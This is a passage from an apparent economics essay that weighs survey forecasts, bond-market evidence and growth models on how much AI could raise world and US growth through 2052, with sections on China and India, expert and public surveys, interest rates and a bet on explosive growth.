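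There are good reasons to doubt a result as low as 2%. Each region in the model must use one method for its whole economy, so it can't use AI in its offices and clinics while people still farm by hand. In practice, 16% of working-age people in the Global South already use AI, mostly without buying expensive machines. The model also fixes each region's TFP growth in advance, with no catch-up for sub-Saharan Africa, so cheap advice and new discoveries can't raise it. Part of the world's gain also comes later, with output 23% higher by 2100 with transformative AI, after regions have had time to build up capital.

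The model is more convincing about robots and data centres than about software. At current prices, robots cost more than workers paid $3 an hour, and a country that must borrow at 10% will buy fewer of them. Software costs almost nothing to copy, although running it uses expensive chips.

### China and India

China and India will produce 43.6% of world growth in 2026, according to IMF forecasts compiled in Voronoi's *Who's Powering Global Economic Growth in 2026?* China's output is more than twice India's, so an extra percentage point of growth in China adds 0.2 points to the world rate, compared with 0.08 points for India.

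China's growth is already slowing. The IMF expects 4.5% in 2026, down from 5% in 2025, and in the OECD's long-run baseline, China's contribution to world growth fades away by the late 2050s. If Chinese growth per person fell from 4% to 2%, world growth would fall by 0.4 percentage points, cancelling half the gain from two extra points of growth in every advanced economy. AI and robots may have to speed up China's growth considerably just to keep its contribution at its current level.

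China seems well placed to use these technologies. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which cheap labour delays its adoption until 2042. Its workforce is shrinking, so employers have a growing reason to automate. Figures on AI use are less reliable because Microsoft has little data on usage in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). If capital did flow to the United States, Chinese savers would earn some of the profits, which would count towards China's national income but not its GDP.

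India has more to gain from catching up than China and less reason to automate. Its income per person is about two-fifths of China's, its wages are low, and its population is still growing. Much of its export success has come from software and business services, which AI can do more easily than factory work. India could lose some of these exports to AI, but AI could also make doctors, teachers and small firms at home more productive. Because most Indians don't work in export services, the productivity gains could outweigh the lost exports, but that depends on how intensively people use AI.

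If India's output per person grows 5% a year, the country would produce about 17% of world output by 2052, twice its present share. Faster Indian growth in the 2040s would therefore raise world growth by much more than the same growth would today, though it would have less time to affect the result by 2052.

If AI added two percentage points to annual growth in China, India and all the advanced economies, but nothing elsewhere, world growth would rise to about 3.4% and world GDP per person would reach roughly $45,000 in 2052. A light take-off would also require growth to rise by about 2.4 points in the remaining third of the world economy, which includes Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.

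## Surveys, forecasts and market prices

No model covers automation, research, robots, energy and poorer countries together, so forecasters have to combine them by judgment. Researchers have collected many such judgments since 2025, and investors make their own when they buy thirty-year bonds. Most forecasters expect AI to raise growth somewhat, but few expect a light take-off.

### What economists and AI experts expect

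*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey so far, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute questioned 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

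Participants forecast average US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. They first gave a forecast based on everything they believed, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

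The table gives median forecasts of GDP growth, in per cent a year, and the average chance each group gave to rapid progress. It combines the two groups of AI experts.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI | Chance of rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 14% |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 13% |
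| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 18% |

With rapid AI progress, the median forecast for economists and AI experts together is 4.0% growth in the late 2040s. These figures are for total output, so if the American population grows by about 0.3% a year, the economists' forecast of 2.5% is equivalent to 2.2% per person, and their 3.5% with rapid AI progress is equivalent to 3.2%. Even with rapid progress, only the AI experts and the public expect growth per person in the United States to reach 4.2%, and only in the late 2040s. The extra percentage point of American growth that economists expect from rapid AI progress would add less than 0.2 points to world growth if other countries gained nothing.

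The economists are still more optimistic than most official forecasters. Eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists are also very unsure. Their typical 80% range for the late 2040s is 0.4% to 5.0%, which implies about a 15% chance that American growth per person will reach 4.2% in those years. If AI advances rapidly, the range is 1% to 7%.

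Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The 14% estimate also predates AI's mathematical breakthroughs of late 2026. It now looks low for the intellectual half of the scenario, but robots that can help in any home or factory by 2030 still seem unlikely.

### Why capable AI changes the forecasts so little

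Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies take time to affect growth, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists other reasons, including trade wars, an ageing population, low immigration and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some economists also feared that rapid progress could cause unrest, war or a catastrophe.

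The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these problems. A few doubted that American GDP would mean much in such a world.

Delay is a good reason to expect little by 2030, but it doesn't explain the forecasts for the late 2040s. If AI could outperform people at most work by 2030, firms would have had at least 15 years to reorganize. Yet the economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. They may think that most of the gain would come in the 2030s and then fade, or that some bottlenecks would last. As Karger and colleagues note, the economists may also have stayed too close to the past because the survey showed them historical data prominently.

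With rapid AI, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Labour productivity would grow by 4.0% a year, but GDP would grow more slowly because fewer people would be working. The economists also expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly below the 2.8% that a light take-off requires for the world.

### Newer forecasts for rich and poor countries

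The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly puts new questions to a panel of experts. In June and July 2026 it asked them about growth outside the United States, which makes their answers much more useful for estimating the world average. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects that, if AI progresses rapidly, GDP will grow by 5% in advanced economies in 2050 and by nearly 6% in emerging and developing ones.

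Weighting these rates by today's shares of world output gives total growth of about 5.6%. The world's population will probably be growing by about 0.5% a year by then, so output per person would grow by roughly 5%, faster than in a light take-off. But this forecast is for one year near the end of the period. If growth climbed steadily from 2% now to 5% in 2050, world GDP per person would reach about $49,000 in 2052. These experts' typical forecast for a world with rapid AI therefore falls well short of $60,000.

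The experts expect AI to help rich countries more than emerging economies. Some respondents argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, so growth of 5% would more than double their rate. Emerging economies already grew by 4.4% in 2025, so growth of 6% in 2050 would be a smaller increase. But emerging economies will probably slow down as they catch up, so reaching 6% would require a larger boost than the 2025 figure suggests.

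In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI could do most work, the median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2050 would be at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in emerging ones.

### What the American public expects

The Anthropic Institute surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 for the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation, but it didn't ask about GDP.

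The table gives cumulative answers for four of the tasks.

| Task | AI can do it already | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Build a working software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business without employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time needed for that work by a third. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to save at least half the time.

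Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model, and the median result was GDP growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, or about 5% per person. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%. Only 3,259 people answered every question the model needed, and they may have been more interested in AI than the rest. The model's remaining settings came from its "substantial change" scenario, which produces growth of 5.4%, and this partly explains why the public's median is so close to that scenario's result.

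When Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the median forecast was much lower, at 2.4% a year for 2025–2029. The 5.3% applies only to the final year, but the August answers still imply average growth of about 3.4% a year from 2024 to 2030. People seem to expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect. They may be overlooking what their own beliefs imply, or they may be sensibly allowing for problems that the model leaves out.

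### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham collected 14 estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, in Acemoglu's paper, to 30, in Epoch AI's GATE model. If ranges are counted at their midpoints, half the estimates are below about 0.7 points and only four exceed 1.5. The two highest, 18 and 30, are growth rates rather than additions to growth, and both come from models in which machines eventually do nearly all work. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

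Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", which fairly describes the extremes. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh's baseline has machines doing every task within twenty. Those assumptions would produce very different growth rates even in the same economic model.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of economists' forecasts.

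| Source of the spread in GDP forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last row is tiny partly because these economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress below 7%, and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by just 0.13 points. Among people who expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20%, the same disagreement about its likelihood would make growth forecasts differ far more.

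Respondents who chose the same category may also have disagreed about AI, because "rapid" covers everything from AI that just meets the description to AI far beyond it. Many pictured quick progress in software and slower progress in robots. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about economics, since the median forecasts for the late 2040s under the same rapid scenario were 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts.

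### Employers and interests

People who work for AI companies have a reason to expect large effects, because high expectations help their employers raise money. Anthropic's institute, for example, ran the August survey. But some people may also join AI companies because they already expect large effects. Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that explosive growth was plausible, and later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Academic economists may be biased in the other direction, since many have built their careers on models in which growth stays steady.

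The surveys only weakly support the idea that employers determine forecasts, and a person's training seems to matter at least as much. AI experts and economists both expected 2.5% growth for 2025–2029. A related survey by the institute in February 2026 separated computer scientists from industry and policy experts. Assuming rapid AI, the computer scientists gave a median forecast of 5.0% for 2025–2029, compared with 4.0% for the industry and policy experts and 3.0% for economists.

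Funding could also bias a survey. Open Philanthropy, which has long treated AI as potentially transformative, paid for the study by Karger and colleagues. But the study found modest expectations, so it is hard to argue that the funding biased the results toward the funder's view.

### How the 2023 forecasts have done

World growth per person was an ordinary 2% to 2.5% or so in both 2023 and 2025, the first two target years of the Metaculus tournament, so the Pros' forecast of "business as usual" has been right so far. The public forecasts are harder to judge because the question's wording is unclear.

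| Reading of the question | Forecast for 2023 | Outcome | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in that year alone | 3.47% | 2–2.5% | 2.73% | 2–2.5% |
| Average growth since 2020 | 3.47% | About 3.4% | 2.73% | About 2.9% |

On the second reading, which seems more likely, the forecasts were good. But the public question stayed open, so some people may have updated their answers after much of the data was available.

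The forecast that American productivity would grow about 2.5% a year is a better test of judgment. Productivity in nonfarm businesses has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. The forecasters were right to expect an improvement, but most of it came before generative AI spread, so it probably had little to do with the automation they emphasized.

Short-term accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy about 2052, because it mostly depends on knowing the recent trend, while a forecast for 2052 depends on whether that trend will break. Anyone who predicted 2% for every year would have done about as well on world growth. Forecasters would also have given the same answer for 2025 whether or not they expected a take-off in the 2030s.

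### Growth and interest rates

Investors lose money if they misjudge growth, so their behaviour may be more informative than a survey. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Economists write this as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person

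The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. The coefficient θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The table assumes impatience of 0.5% a year and shows the effect of raising expected growth from 2% to 4.2%.

| θ | Rate with 2% growth | Rate with 4.2% growth | Rise, points |
|---|---|---|---|
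| 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 8.9% | 4.4 |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. They added that fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people who may not survive have little reason to save. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that saving matters less if the future brings either complete abundance or human extinction. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so Chow and colleagues argued that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly mistaken.

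Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2.5% in 2025, compared with about 1.5% in early 2023 and about 4% in 2000. With a θ of 1, business as usual would produce a yield of 2.5%. Higher expected growth could explain the rise since 2023, but so could large government deficits and AI companies' demand for capital.

Long-term bond yields are weak evidence about outcomes that investors consider unlikely. Suppose investors expect 2% growth until 2032, then a 15% chance of 4.2% growth for the rest of a 30-year bond's term. With a θ of 1, certainty about the faster growth would raise the yield by about 1.8 percentage points, but a 15% chance raises it by only 0.2. Yields often move that much within a few weeks for other reasons.

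A small chance of explosive growth can raise long-term bond yields only slightly. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of growth so fast that a dollar in thirty years would be almost worthless to them. A thirty-year bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases, so its price should fall by no more than 10%, which adds at most 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50% chance could add 2.3 points, which would be much harder to miss. Low yields are therefore reasonable evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth the most likely outcome, but they don't show that investors rule it out.

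### How bonds react to new AI models

In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If investors took each release as news of faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead, yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The result also held in a larger test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, again fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. This makes chance a less likely explanation, because unrelated news would not normally lower yields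 mainly around the more impressive releases.

The size of the effect is still hard to believe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron count 17 releases in the earlier study. If each had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, together they would have lowered them by 1.7 points. But long-term yields were higher at the end of 2024 than at the start of 2023. Either the falls soon reversed, or other forces pushed yields up by more than two points between releases.

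The falls in yields are also hard to interpret. In the simple formula, lower yields imply lower expected growth in consumption, and Andrews and Farboodi interpreted them that way in the version covering 2023 and 2024. But it would be strange for investors to become more pessimistic about growth whenever AI improves faster than expected, and Kung and Paron doubt that this is the full explanation. A lower perceived risk of extinction would also lower yields. So would greater uncertainty, because worried people save more and prefer safe assets. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, which could make government bonds safer and lower their yields even as investors became more optimistic.

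Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has shown how much the answer depends on the model. His paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which households differ and AI can automate most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Rates can fall partly because people who depend on wages want safe savings in case AI takes their jobs, even if the average person gets richer.

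In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), interest rates instead rise well before any breakthrough. People expect their wealth when advanced AI arrives to matter greatly for their later position, so they compete to accumulate it beforehand. Maresca has therefore found good reasons for rates both to rise and to fall.

AI's effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth it brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly makes today's goods cheaper, people will have plenty of them later and little reason to save. But if it brings valuable new products, such as drugs that add ten healthy years of life, people may save more now to afford them, which would lower rates.

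So many forces affect yields that neither their level nor their reaction to new AI models can distinguish business as usual from a light take-off that starts in the 2030s. Yields are evidence against the view that most investors expect explosive growth soon, though Maresca's later model is a reason for caution even about that.

### A bet on explosive growth

Ben Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. The United States last grew that fast when it mobilized for the Second World War. Moll doubts that growth will reach even 10%, so the bet leaves him a wide margin for error.

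That margin makes the bet useless as a test of a light take-off. Moll would still win if American income per person grew by 14% every year from 2027 to 2033, reaching 2.5 times its starting level. Moll would also win under stagnation, business as usual or growth of 4.2%. Of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, only the extreme one, with growth per person of about 16% in the year to 2030, would make Moll lose, and only narrowly.

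The bet also covers only one country and ends 19 years before 2052. A bet on average world growth over several years would be more informative, for example on whether GDP per person will grow by more than 3% a year from 2027 to 2036. Average growth would be well below 3% if current trends continued, but would exceed 3% or come close if a take-off began by about 2031.
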